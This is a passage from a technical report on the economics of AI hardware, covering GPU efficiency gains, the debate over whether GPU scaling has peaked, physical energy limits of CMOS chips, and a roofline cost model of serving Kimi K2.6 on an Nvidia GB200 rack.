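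Performance per watt rose less than performance per chip. Dally gives a gain of 1,250-fold, also counting sparsity, which implies that the B200 uses about four times as much power as the K20X. Adding a second die doubled the power. The other four factors multiply to 2,400, and performance per watt would have risen by that much if they had all been pure efficiency gains. The shortfall suggests that roughly a factor of two in performance came from putting more power through each die. Even without sparsity, efficiency rose about 600-fold, far more than the hundredfold cut in energy per operation that a thousandfold cheaper rack would need.

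The same methods can't deliver a gain that large again. At a generous estimate, going down to one-bit numbers would make chips 4 times faster, a stricter sparsity pattern 2 times and lower overhead 1.12 times, for a combined speedup of about ninefold. The corresponding gains between 2012 and 2024 multiplied to 800. In his 2024 slides, Dally suggests about another tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. Even a ninefold speedup may be optimistic, because it requires models that work with one-bit numbers and only a quarter of their weights. Both changes remove information from the model, so a model that works with either one may not work with both.

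### An earlier warning about specialised chips

Before most of these gains, *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) argued that specialised chips would soon run out of improvements. It measured how much of a chip's progress came from good design and how much from better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how fast a chip should be, given its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power. They then divided each chip's actual gain by the gain expected from its physical resources. A result of 1 means that the designers got no more out of the available silicon than their predecessors had.

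Better chip design contributed little in mature fields. Specialised Bitcoin-mining chips became 510 times as fast for their area, but better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and design for only the remaining 1.7. GPUs became 13 to 16 times as good at drawing video games, and design accounted for a factor of between 1.0 and 1.6. Switching to a new kind of chip brought a huge but one-time gain, with the best mining chips about 600,000 times as good as the baseline CPU.

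Neural networks looked more promising. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied versions that researchers had built on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire after manufacture. Better design had improved results by up to six times within only four years. They expected the gains to level off as the field matured. They projected another 2.1 to 3.4 times the performance for the best chips on a 5-nanometre process, which they took to be the last generation. In a summary for the blog Computer Architecture Today, they described gains from optimisation as non-recurring, because a designer can use each improvement only once.

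Nvidia's GPUs then improved by much more than that, with dense operations per die rising about 40-fold from the V100 to the B200. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the projection was limited to FPGAs and the neural networks of the time. But it shows how much a designer can gain when the task can change. AI developers accepted numbers with fewer bits as long as the finished model still worked, whereas a video game has to produce the same picture on every chip.

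Counting transistors as Fuchs and Wentzlaff did also changes how to interpret Dally's breakdown. Their formula gives about 5 billion transistors for an 800-square-millimetre die at 28 nanometres and about 100 billion at 5 nanometres, so two of the newer dies would have 40 times as many transistors as one older die. Dividing the 5,000-fold gain by 40 leaves 125 for design. By Dally's figures, number formats and sparsity account for 64 of that, which leaves a factor of about 2 for everything else. The estimate ignores changes in power and clock speed, but it suggests that complex instructions helped partly because smaller transistors left room for large matrix circuits. Dally's threefold gain from the process covers only efficiency, not this extra room.

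The 2019 projection was too low for AI, but its reasoning fits what happened. Most of the later gain came from steps that designers can take only a limited number of times.

### Did GPUs peak in 2018?

In December 2025, *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) made a stronger version of this argument. It claimed that GPUs had reached their best performance per cost around 2018 and that Nvidia had since added one-off features: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, had worked for years on running models with fewer bits. He considered the list complete and argued that another change of format would save memory but reduce computing speed, or the reverse. Improvements to whole racks could continue, but he expected those to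 run out in 2026 or 2027.

His argument starts from the difficulty of moving data. Smaller transistors let a chip do arithmetic with little time and energy, but a larger memory has to be further from the arithmetic units, so moving data between them takes more of both. Dettmers argues that a company could easily build a chip with an enormous peak throughput, but that no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough. Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally, makes much the same point about specialised chips in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, written with Turakhia and Han, which treats arithmetic as using almost no resources and access to the main memory as using a lot.

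The date is the weakest part of the claim. Dally dates the arrival of 16-bit numbers to around 2015 and Tensor Cores to 2017, so two of the listed features came before the supposed peak. Performance per dollar also kept rising after 2018. On Epoch AI's bit-weighted measure, the GB300 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

But progress slowed. By the same measure, the GB300 has 37 times the P100's performance per dollar. By 2017, the V100 was already about six times as fast as the P100 with numbers of the same length. If those two chips cost about the same, performance per dollar rose only about another sixfold in the following eight years, or roughly 25% a year. If the V100 cost more, less of the gain came early and the later rate was higher.

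Dettmers's claim about the kind of gain is better supported. Dense operations per die have risen 40-fold since the V100. Shorter number formats account for a factor of 4 if each halving in length doubled throughput, or 8 by Dally's accounting. That leaves a factor of 5 to 10 for the manufacturing process, extra power and better design combined.

Hardware in use in 2026 also gives Dettmers's case some support. The GB300 does arithmetic faster than the GB200 but has no more memory bandwidth, so decode gained little. Operators have begun to use up the gain from 4-bit numbers. Most of the early set-ups SemiAnalysis recorded for running DeepSeek V4, a 2026 model, used 4-bit expert weights and 8-bit attention weights. Dettmers wrote in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* in January 2026 that he had left this field partly because efficiency research was bringing diminishing returns. One specialist's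 change of subject is only modest evidence, but he had more reason than most to believe in further gains.

None of this establishes Dettmers's claim that GPUs will "no longer improve meaningfully". His list covers features that Nvidia has already built, and nobody could have predicted the next one from those before it. For example, clipping and group scaling made 4-bit numbers usable after simpler methods had lost too much accuracy for years.

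### How much of the peak goes unused

Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels at the cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers within a week. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's operations on a GPU. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu mainly argued that developers use only a small part of the hardware they already have. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20% of peak throughput, and inference often reaches less than 10%. He also argued that current models lag behind the hardware because developers trained them on older chips, and that training in 4 bits would bring further gains.

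The two men were partly talking about different things. Dettmers was concerned with how high peak performance can go, and Fu with how much of it a real workload achieves. When they debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the overhead of moving data and Fu the performance that developers leave unused. Both could be right, because higher utilisation would lower the cost per token and the cost of training without changing peak operations per dollar.

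Software has produced large gains on unchanged chips. According to Dally, six months of tuning made the H100 between 2.5 and 3 times as fast on a standard set of benchmarks. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports a more extreme case. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro first ran on AMD's MI355X, each chip produced about 20 tokens a second. After 26 days and 31 sets of software changes, it produced 110 times as many. Most of that gain was recovery from a very poor start, so it gives little indication of how much a well-tuned system could still improve.

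Training could gain at most fivefold by going from 20% of peak to 100%, and no real system reaches 100%. Reaching 50% would give a 2.5-fold gain. If the 20% is measured against the sparse peak, the run already reaches 40% of the dense peak, and an unpruned model cannot use the difference between the two peaks. Training in 4 bits would not be an extra gain on top of Dally's factors, because the B200's headline figure already assumes 4-bit arithmetic.

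Much of the apparent 20-fold room for improvement in inference running at 5% of peak doesn't exist. Memory speed limits decode, the stage that generates output tokens, so low arithmetic utilisation is normal even with excellent software. Larger batches raise utilisation, but they make every user wait longer for each token.

Some engineers expect much more from designing the model, the kernels and the chip together. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, the firm's founder, argues that a series of such twofold gains can multiply into a hundredfold one. One of his examples is DeepSeek, whose engineers sized the model's experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips. But when the model changes, part of the gain counts as lower cost at fixed capability.

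For a fixed model, the share of memory bandwidth used during decode is a better guide to how much faster decode could get. Epoch AI's model of inference implied a share of 30%, so perfect software and networking could make decode a little over three times as fast on the same chips. Any further gain would require faster memory or reading less data per token.

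## Physical limits: how much room is left in the transistor and the wire

Software can bring a workload closer to a chip's peak performance, but energy limits how high that peak can go, because every operation turns electricity into heat. For a rack to compute a thousand times more cheaply, its chips would need to use about a hundredth of Blackwell's energy per operation. The most detailed estimate of the physical limit allows for that, but chipmakers' plans would deliver only a small part of the improvement. The estimate and the plans both concern peak operations per joule, which limits peak operations per dollar as long as electricity costs money.

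### Where the energy goes

A transistor is a switch, and metal wires connect each switch to the ones it controls. To send a 1, the chip charges a wire to the supply voltage, about 0.7 volts. To send a 0, it drains the charge, and the stored energy becomes heat. Reading memory works much the same way over longer wires. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical energy figures for modern chips. A femtojoule (fJ) is a thousandth of a picojoule.

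| Task | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 fJ |
| One 16-bit operation | about 150 fJ |
| Moving a bit across the chip | 600 fJ |
| Moving a bit off the chip | 1,000–10,000 fJ |
| Reading a bit from DRAM | about 5,000 fJ |

Fetching two 16-bit numbers from DRAM, the type of memory in an HBM stack, takes about 160,000 femtojoules, a thousand times the energy of the operation on them. Decode is affected most because it reuses each number least.

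Wires have become more important inside the processor too. A smaller transistor needs less energy to switch, but a wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, has stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. A new transistor shape, the FinFET, cut leakage (the current that flows through transistors when they are off) by orders of magnitude. Forecasters in the early 2000s had expected leakage to overtake all other uses of power within the decade.

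### Landauer's bound

The lowest possible energy cost of ordinary computing comes from erasing information. Erasing a bit forces two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings have to take up the difference as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer's bound on that heat is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature (300 K), it comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the ln 2, but the difference is negligible at their level of precision.)

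Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and then discarding them erases at most 32 bits, so the lower bound on the energy required is about 9 × 10^-20 joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation, nearly eight million times as much.

Part of this gap exists because transistors have to switch reliably. Heat makes electrons jump over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(-E/kT), so a barrier near Landauer's bound would let bits flip almost at random. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 5 × 10^26 switches a year. Limiting it to one error a year requires a barrier of about 61 kT, or 2.5 × 10^-19 joules, which is about 90 times Landauer's bound.

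*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* points out that a machine could in principle recover most of the energy in the barrier and dissipate only kT ln 2 for the erasure. Conventional chips lose all of that energy every time they switch. They also need many switches per operation and have to charge the wires between them, which accounts for most of the rest of the gap.

### An estimate of the ceiling

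Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a conventional chip could become if engineers optimised it entirely for energy. Their model adds the energy of the switches to the energy of the wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here N is the number of transistors that switch during one 4-bit operation, and each charges one wire. They gave every quantity a range and drew random values from all the ranges at once, treating each order of magnitude as equally likely.

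| Quantity | Range | Midpoint on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| N, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 20 to 200 pF | 63 pF |
| L, wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

The lower value of N comes from a minimal 4-bit multiplier. It needs about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at any time. The upper value allows for control circuits and other overhead. Voltage is the most disputed quantity. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues thought the error correction needed at that voltage would cancel the savings. Some engineers put the practical minimum at 0.2 volts and others at 0.5.

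At the midpoints, switches and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, so one joule is enough for about 9 × 10^15 operations. The random draws give a lower typical value of 4.7 × 10^15, because the larger of the two energies dominates the total. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 either way.

The model covers digital chips that store bits as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of every switch as heat. It includes only the wires within the arithmetic circuits and leaves out moving data to and from memory, which makes its ceiling optimistic, particularly for decode.

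Compared with the H100, the estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. To make this comparison, Ho and colleagues assumed the full quadratic saving from shorter numbers, so that a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. Real chips gain much less. A GB200 chip does 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and about a quarter as many 16-bit ones. Assuming that it draws 1.2 kilowatts and a GB300 chip 1.4 kilowatts, the room left is:

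| Chip and precision | Operations per joule | Room below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207 times |
| GB200, 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^12 | 140 times |
| GB200, 4-bit | 8.3 × 10^12 | 560 times |
| GB300, 4-bit | 1.1 × 10^13 | 440 times |

In 16-bit arithmetic, Blackwell used up about a third of the H100's remaining room for improvement. In 4-bit arithmetic the room is 440-fold, larger than the original 207-fold, because a Blackwell chip delivers less than half the 4-bit operations per joule that the sixteenfold rule would predict for an H100. Some of that room would therefore come from building chips around 4-bit arithmetic instead of supporting many formats.

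If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log scale, there is roughly an 80% chance that the ceiling is at least 100 times the GB300's efficiency, and a 30% chance that it is at least 1,000 times. These probabilities depend on ranges that Ho and colleagues chose partly by judgement, and they call their model a first attempt.

### The argument from wire energy

Jacob Cannell reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay that compares computers with the brain. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is close to the wavelength of an electron. Each tile copies the bit to the next, losing at least the energy needed to represent a bit reasonably reliably, between 0.1 and 1 electronvolt. A millimetre contains a million tiles, so moving a bit that far takes about 100 femtojoules at 1 volt, or perhaps 10 femtojoules at 0.1 volts with heavy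 error correction.

Measured values for wires on chips fall in the same range, which Cannell took as evidence that the wires were already near a lower limit. He also estimated that a 2021 GPU moved a few hundred electrons each time a transistor switched, compared with a minimum of one. That would put GPUs about 100 times above the limit, or closer to 10 times after allowing for the wires attached to each transistor.

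In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a prize in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, and the physicist Steven Byrnes challenged the tile model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. Byrnes argued that a chip wire charges almost evenly along its whole length, so it doesn't copy a bit from tile to tile. The energy loss comes from charging the wire's capacitance, and it grows with the square of the voltage.

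Ho and colleagues' figures help to separate the two models. By the ordinary formula, a millimetre of wire with a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads takes about 100 femtojoules to charge to 0.7 volts, so the formula explains present chips as well as Cannell's tile model does. At 0.1 volts, the formula gives 2 femtojoules, a fifth of the minimum that Cannell's model allows.

Byrnes thought the voltage in a chip's wires could in principle go much lower. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of less than 1 millivolt would stand out from the noise in a wire. Chips use the same voltage for both, so their wires lose roughly a million times more energy than necessary.

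Another entrant, spxtr, used ordinary cable as a counterexample. By the calculation reproduced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable can carry data at a loss of about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 1/200 of the supposed floor. Such a cable is far too thick for a chip, but a thermodynamic limit would apply to it too. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had found Cannell's view persuasive enough to give a talk on it, became much more sceptical.

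Cannell replied to critics that his limits applied only to conventional computers, and the two sides nearly agree on that narrower claim. Using millivolt wires would require either a new kind of switch or billions of tiny voltage converters, one for each transistor. Byrnes described laboratory work on both, including a converter project at IBM that its researchers seem to have dropped, and didn't expect either to reach factories soon. The tile model is probably wrong as physics, but Cannell's estimate that GPUs could improve 10 to 100 times overlaps with Ho and colleagues' range, even though Erdil, who co-wrote that paper, also won a share of the prize for challenging him.

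### Transistor and memory density in 2026

Shrinking a chip's parts shortens the wires between them, so density affects energy use as well as the number of transistors on a wafer. TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and many others, began volume production on its N2 process in the fourth quarter of 2025. The improvements planned after N2 are modest, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*.

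| Change of process | Production | Density gain | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2P to A16 | 2027 | 1.07–1.10 times (whole chip) | 15–20% lower |
| N2P to N2U | 2028 | 1.02–1.03 times (logic) | 8–10% lower |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 | 1.23 times (logic) | 25–30% lower |
| A14 to A13 | 2029 | 1.06 times (logic) | not given |

A14 is the only full generation in the table. If every later generation also cut power by 25–30%, a hundredfold reduction would take 13 to 16 of them, or about 40 years at the present pace. Faster progress would have to come from circuit design, packaging or lower voltages.

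On-chip memory has shrunk even less. Processors keep the data they need most urgently in SRAM, which sits on the same die as the arithmetic units. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that one SRAM cell took up 0.021 square micrometres in TSMC's N3E process, the same as in the older N5. The cell is still that size in N2, according to TSMC's *Memory*. Better layout has nevertheless raised the density of the whole memory array from the 32 megabits per square millimetre that Lammers gives for the N5 generation to 38.1, a 19% gain over two generations. *A 37.8 Mb/mm² SRAM in Intel 18A Technology* reports almost the same density for Intel's competing process.

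A14 may do slightly better. TSMC expects a chip that is half logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits to become 1.2 times as dense. If only the logic shrank, the chip would become 1.10 times as dense, so the SRAM, the analogue circuits or both must shrink too, although the figures are too rounded to show by how much.

Denser chips aren't necessarily cheaper, because the cost of manufacturing each square millimetre has risen. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2025) concludes that the cost and energy advantages of scaling have almost disappeared. TSMC's power figures suggest this is too pessimistic about energy. A14 will make logic cheaper only if a finished wafer costs less than 1.23 times as much as an N2 wafer.

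The schedule has also slipped. A16 moved back to 2027, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that developing a new process and bringing it to high volume now takes five to seven years (TrendForce, 2026). The industry's shared forecast, IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices & Systems*, used to give 2028 as the year when the finest wiring would reach a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 8 nanometres. It now gives 2033, partly because makers have found other ways to save space, such as moving the power supply to the back of the chip.

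Imec, a Belgian research institute that plans further ahead than most manufacturers, expects the spacing between neighbouring transistors to stay at 42 nanometres for several generations. Tom's Hardware calls this almost an admission that classical scaling is running out. Imec expects later gains in density to come from building upwards. Samsung has demonstrated stacked transistors at the same spacing, according to *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* (2026).

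Ho and colleagues' model assumes that the wire per switch is about five times as long as the spacing. A spacing of 42 nanometres therefore gives 210 nanometres of wire, more than the top of their range. With present-day capacitance, 0.6 volts and 300 switches per operation, that length allows about 2.2 × 10^14 operations per joule, only 20 times the GB300's figure. Stacking could improve on this by shortening the wires, and the number of switches is uncertain by a factor of ten either way. But most of the 440-fold room for improvement depends on reductions in spacing, voltage and capacitance that no manufacturer has scheduled.

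### Ways round the limit

Several kinds of computer avoid one or more of the model's assumptions. None is close to replacing the GPU for large models.

**Reversible computing** recovers the energy in a wire instead of turning it into heat. The circuit changes the voltage gradually, and the slower the change, the less energy it loses. The machine also has to avoid erasing intermediate results, so it can't automatically clean up errors at every step as an ordinary chip does. Cannell wrote in 2023 that hardly anyone was working on reversible computing.

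Saving energy by running chips more slowly also faces an economic obstacle. Suppose that halving a chip's speed halves its energy per operation. The operator then needs twice as many chips to do the same work in the same time. In the rack budget where hardware is 90% of the cost and electricity 10%, hardware would rise to 180% of the original total and electricity would fall to 5%, so the work would cost 85% more. Slowing the chips would save money only if electricity originally cost more than twice as much as hardware.

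**Analogue computing** represents a number by an amount of charge or current, so one small device can do a multiplication. Random fluctuations limit its precision, and each extra bit requires about four times as many electrons. Cannell estimates that an 8-bit multiplication needs about 100,000 electrons, or roughly a femtojoule. Ho and colleagues' ceiling implies almost the same energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication. At 4 bits, analogue arithmetic could in theory use dozens of times less energy than digital. The best results in Cannell's survey came from accelerators with less than 4-bit precision. A practical system also needs energy to convert its results back to digital form.

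**In-memory computing** does the arithmetic where the weights are stored, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. At 5,000 femtojoules a bit, fetching a 4-bit weight from DRAM takes about 200 times as much energy as one 4-bit operation on a GB300, so decode could benefit most. The obstacle is capacity. Storing Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights in SRAM at N2's density would take about 105,000 square millimetres of silicon, or 130 of the largest dies a lithography machine can print, before adding any circuits for arithmetic. TSMC is developing denser alternatives to SRAM that store bits as magnetism or electrical resistance.

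**Photonic computing** uses light, which can travel a long way with little loss. But its wavelength is about a thousand times that of an electron in a chip, so optical parts are too bulky to replace the billions of short wires inside a processor. Byrnes knew of no plan to replace even 90% of the wire length on a chip. Optical links between chips are more advanced. TSMC (2026) planned to start producing an optical engine that year inside the chip package, with twice the power efficiency of a plug-in module on the circuit board. This reduces the energy needed to move data, but the arithmetic is still done electronically.

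### From energy to cost

Even a perfectly efficient chip would save little money at present prices. Let s be electricity's share of the total cost, and suppose that energy per operation falls by a factor e while hardware per operation becomes h times cheaper. The total cost then falls by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s)/h + s/e)

If hardware stays the same and energy use drops to zero, this becomes 1/(1 − s). Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. That makes s about 9%, so free electricity would have cut the total cost by a factor of only 1.1.

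Electricity would account for a larger share of the cost if Nvidia charged less. If we price the chips in the GB300 rack budget at a quarter of their sale price, to remove Nvidia's margin, electricity's share rises from 10% to 18%, and the greatest possible saving from cutting electricity costs rises from 1.11-fold to 1.22-fold.

Electricity matters much more once hardware becomes cheap. With s at 10% and the price of electricity unchanged, the formula gives:

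| Hardware cheaper by | Energy per operation lower by | Total cost lower by |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | no change | 9.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | 92 times |
| 1,000 times | 100 times | 526 times |
| 1,200 times | 440 times | about 1,020 times |

If efficiency could improve only 20-fold, as the calculation with 42-nanometre spacing suggests, operations would become at most 200 times cheaper even if hardware were free. A thousandfold gain in peak operations per dollar would also require electricity at a fifth of its present price or one of the unconventional designs.

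Efficiency is worth far more to an operator that can't get more power. Suppose a site with a fixed grid connection is already full of GB300 chips, each using 2.1 kilowatts including its share of the other equipment. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, halving that power would save about 8 cents per chip-hour. The operator could instead use the freed power to run a second chip for every existing one, with no increase in the electricity bill. In late November 2026 a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, and the hardware for a GB300 cost about $1.44 an hour over five years. Each extra chip would earn about $5.75 an hour after hardware costs but before building, staff and interest, some 70 times the saving on electricity.

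This premium lasts only while the operator can buy more chips and rent them out for well above their cost. Byrnes argued in 2023 that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity to run them. Where chips are scarcer than electricity, or rents have fallen close to cost, efficiency is worth roughly what it saves on the electricity bill.

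## A cost model of running a large model: why memory bandwidth sets the price

The cost per token is a rack's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. For a fixed model, that output depends on memory at least as much as on arithmetic. A worked example of one large open model on one Nvidia rack shows how memory and arithmetic interact, and why a tenfold gain in either can leave the cost per token almost unchanged.

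### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, gave programmers a quick way to find what limits a program's speed. It uses the program's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The highest speed a program can reach is the lower of two limits:

- the chip's peak throughput
- its memory bandwidth × the program's arithmetic intensity

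Put in terms of time, each step takes as long as the slower of its two parts:

step time = max(operations / peak throughput, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

This assumes that a chip can do arithmetic and move data at the same time. If it had to do one after the other, the step would take the sum of the two times, which is at most twice the longer one, as How To Scale Your Model points out.

The two limits meet at an intensity called the ridge point. Below it, a faster processor doesn't help. Williams and his co-authors compared two AMD processors that used the same memory. The newer one had just over four times the peak throughput, and its ridge point was 4.4 operations per byte, up from 1.0. A program that did less than one operation per byte gained nothing from the upgrade.

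The ridge point of Nvidia's GB200 rack is much higher. The rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and has 576 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which is 1,250 operations per byte. The GB300 rack can do more operations a second with the same bandwidth, so its ridge point is 1,875.

During decode, a 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and needs two operations for each token, so a single token gives an intensity of only 4 operations per byte. About 310 tokens have to share each weight before arithmetic becomes the limit. For an H100 running in 16 bits, the number is 298. Kimi K2.6 uses only about a thirtieth of its weights for each token, so it would need nearly 10,000 simultaneous users before the arithmetic on the weights took as long as reading them.

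### One model on one rack

Epoch AI worked through the case of a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit KV cache. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and B is the number of users served at once.

The weights take up 500 gigabytes, so reading them once at 576 terabytes a second takes 0.87 milliseconds. Decoding repeats this read at every step, and each step produces one output token per user. Reading the weights for a thousand steps takes 868 milliseconds, however many users share those steps.

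Kimi caches 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 35 kilobytes per token. The context averages 8,500 tokens during decode, so each user's cache is 0.30 gigabytes. Reading it takes half a microsecond per step, or 0.52 milliseconds over the whole answer.

During prefill, each input token needs 64 billion operations for the weights, so the arithmetic for 8,000 tokens takes 0.71 milliseconds. Attention adds 0.22 milliseconds, assuming 320 multiply-adds per earlier token in each of the model's 64 attention heads (the parallel units that compare tokens) and half the 4-bit speed, because attention runs in 8 bits. Each input token attends only to those before it, so the average is 4,000 earlier tokens.

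**Arithmetic in decode.** The 1,000 output tokens take 0.09 milliseconds for the weights and 0.20 for attention.

| Stage | Arithmetic (ms) | Moving data (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.93 × B | 0.9 |
| Decode, all 1,000 steps | 0.29 × B | 868 + 0.52 × B |

Memory bandwidth limits decode at every batch size, because each extra user adds more time reading the cache than doing arithmetic. Arithmetic speed limits prefill once there are a few users.

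### Batching and overlapping

Since decode leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle and prefill leaves the memory mostly idle, operators run them together. In a technique called chunked prefill, the rack processes pieces of new requests' inputs during the decode steps of older ones. In the ideal case, a full cycle then takes

max(1.22 × B, 869 + 0.52 × B) milliseconds

and produces 1,000 tokens for each user. Arithmetic takes over at about 1,240 users, when the rack produces 820,000 tokens a second. If it ran prefill and decode one after the other with the same number of users, it would produce 465,000.

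Epoch AI puts the crossover lower, at about 870 users. Its article gives the decode arithmetic as 0.3 milliseconds per user per step, but that is the time for all 1,000 steps, and the equation for the full cycle uses 0.5 instead. With prefill rounded up to 1 millisecond, the total is 1.5 milliseconds per user, which implies a ceiling of 667,000 tokens a second. The article then reports 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another. Those two figures come from a more detailed calculation in which attention can't overlap fully with the other work, so they are probably more realistic than 820,000. The simpler model is still good enough for comparing the effects of different changes.

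| Users at once | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 500 | 443,000 | 890 |
| 1,240 | 820,000 | 660 |
| 5,000 | 820,000 | 160 |

Going from 100 users to 1,240 cuts the cost per token by a factor of 7.5 and slows each user by 40%. Beyond that point, extra users only slow everyone down. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study of ideal hardware, found an even better trade-off for a smaller model, Llama 3 70B, with short contexts. Slowing each user by 10% raised the number of tokens per watt nearly 30-fold.

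### Speculative decoding

An operator without enough users can get a similar effect by processing several tokens of the same answer at once. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. One reading of the weights and the cache yields several tokens.

According to Epoch AI, the best versions of speculative decoding triple decode throughput at a fixed batch size, but prefill doesn't speed up, so the overall gain is 1.6-fold to 2-fold. The simple cost model gives a similar result. If the large model checks four tokens for every three it keeps, a rack serving 500 users goes from 443,000 to about 760,000 tokens a second, a 1.7-fold gain. With 5,000 users, speculative decoding would slow the rack down, because it has no spare arithmetic capacity and the work spent on rejected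 guesses is wasted.

### Smaller caches

Kimi's caches cost little to read because the model uses multi-head latent attention, a compression method that DeepSeek introduced. Ordinary attention stores two lists of numbers for every head, while the compressed version stores one short list that all the heads share. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) reports that, in 16-bit precision, OpenAI's older GPT-3 needed 4.5 megabytes of cache per token, while DeepSeek-R1 needs 68.6 kilobytes.

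Compression also raises arithmetic intensity. In ordinary attention, the chip does about one operation per byte of cache, however large the batch. With the compressed cache, all the heads reuse the same data, so a well-optimised program reaches about 200 operations per byte. But working directly on the compressed lists takes more arithmetic, because they are longer than those of a single head. In Kimi, attention takes about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per token in decode as in prefill.

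If Kimi stored full lists for all 64 heads, its cache would be about 28 times as large. The same rack would then run out of memory at roughly 1,400 users and produce at most 65,000 tokens a second, a twelfth of its maximum with compression. The saving from compression counts as a reduction in cost at fixed capability because it came from a new model design.

Developers have continued to shrink the cache. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, keeps a growing cache in only 24 of its 93 layers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The cache for a million tokens takes 22.9 gibibytes at 16-bit precision, about a third of what K2.6 would need. But K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the fixed cost of reading its weights is nearly triple K2.6's at the same precision.

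### Long inputs and reused caches

Longer inputs reduce throughput drastically.

| New input tokens | Arithmetic per request (ms) | Cache reading per request (ms) | Crossover (users) | Ceiling (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.22 | 0.52 | 1,240 | 820,000 |
| 25,000 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 250 | 197,000 |
| 128,000 | 71 | 7.8 | 14 | 14,000 |

From the first row to the last, the input grows 16-fold and the ceiling falls to about a sixtieth. Most of the fall comes from attention in prefill, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the input length. For 25,000 tokens, Epoch AI puts the crossover at 130 users, while the recomputed figure is 250. Counting attention from every input token to the whole input, instead of only to the part before it, would lower the recomputed figure to about 150, so this may explain most of the difference.

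Epoch AI also describes long requests as more limited by memory, but by these formulas they are less limited by it when all of the input is new. Most of an agent's input, however, is already in the cache from earlier requests. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a benchmark built from real coding sessions, where the median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. In its sample session of 20 requests, the last one reads 234,900 tokens from the cache, adds 1,600 new ones and generates 390.

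Processing that input from scratch would take about 215 milliseconds of the rack's arithmetic. With the cache, prefill takes less than 3 milliseconds. Decode adds about 2 milliseconds of arithmetic but 5.6 milliseconds of cache reading, so memory is again the limit. The balance between arithmetic and memory reading varies over a session because early requests contain more new text. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) similarly finds that the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth differs widely between kinds of agent work.

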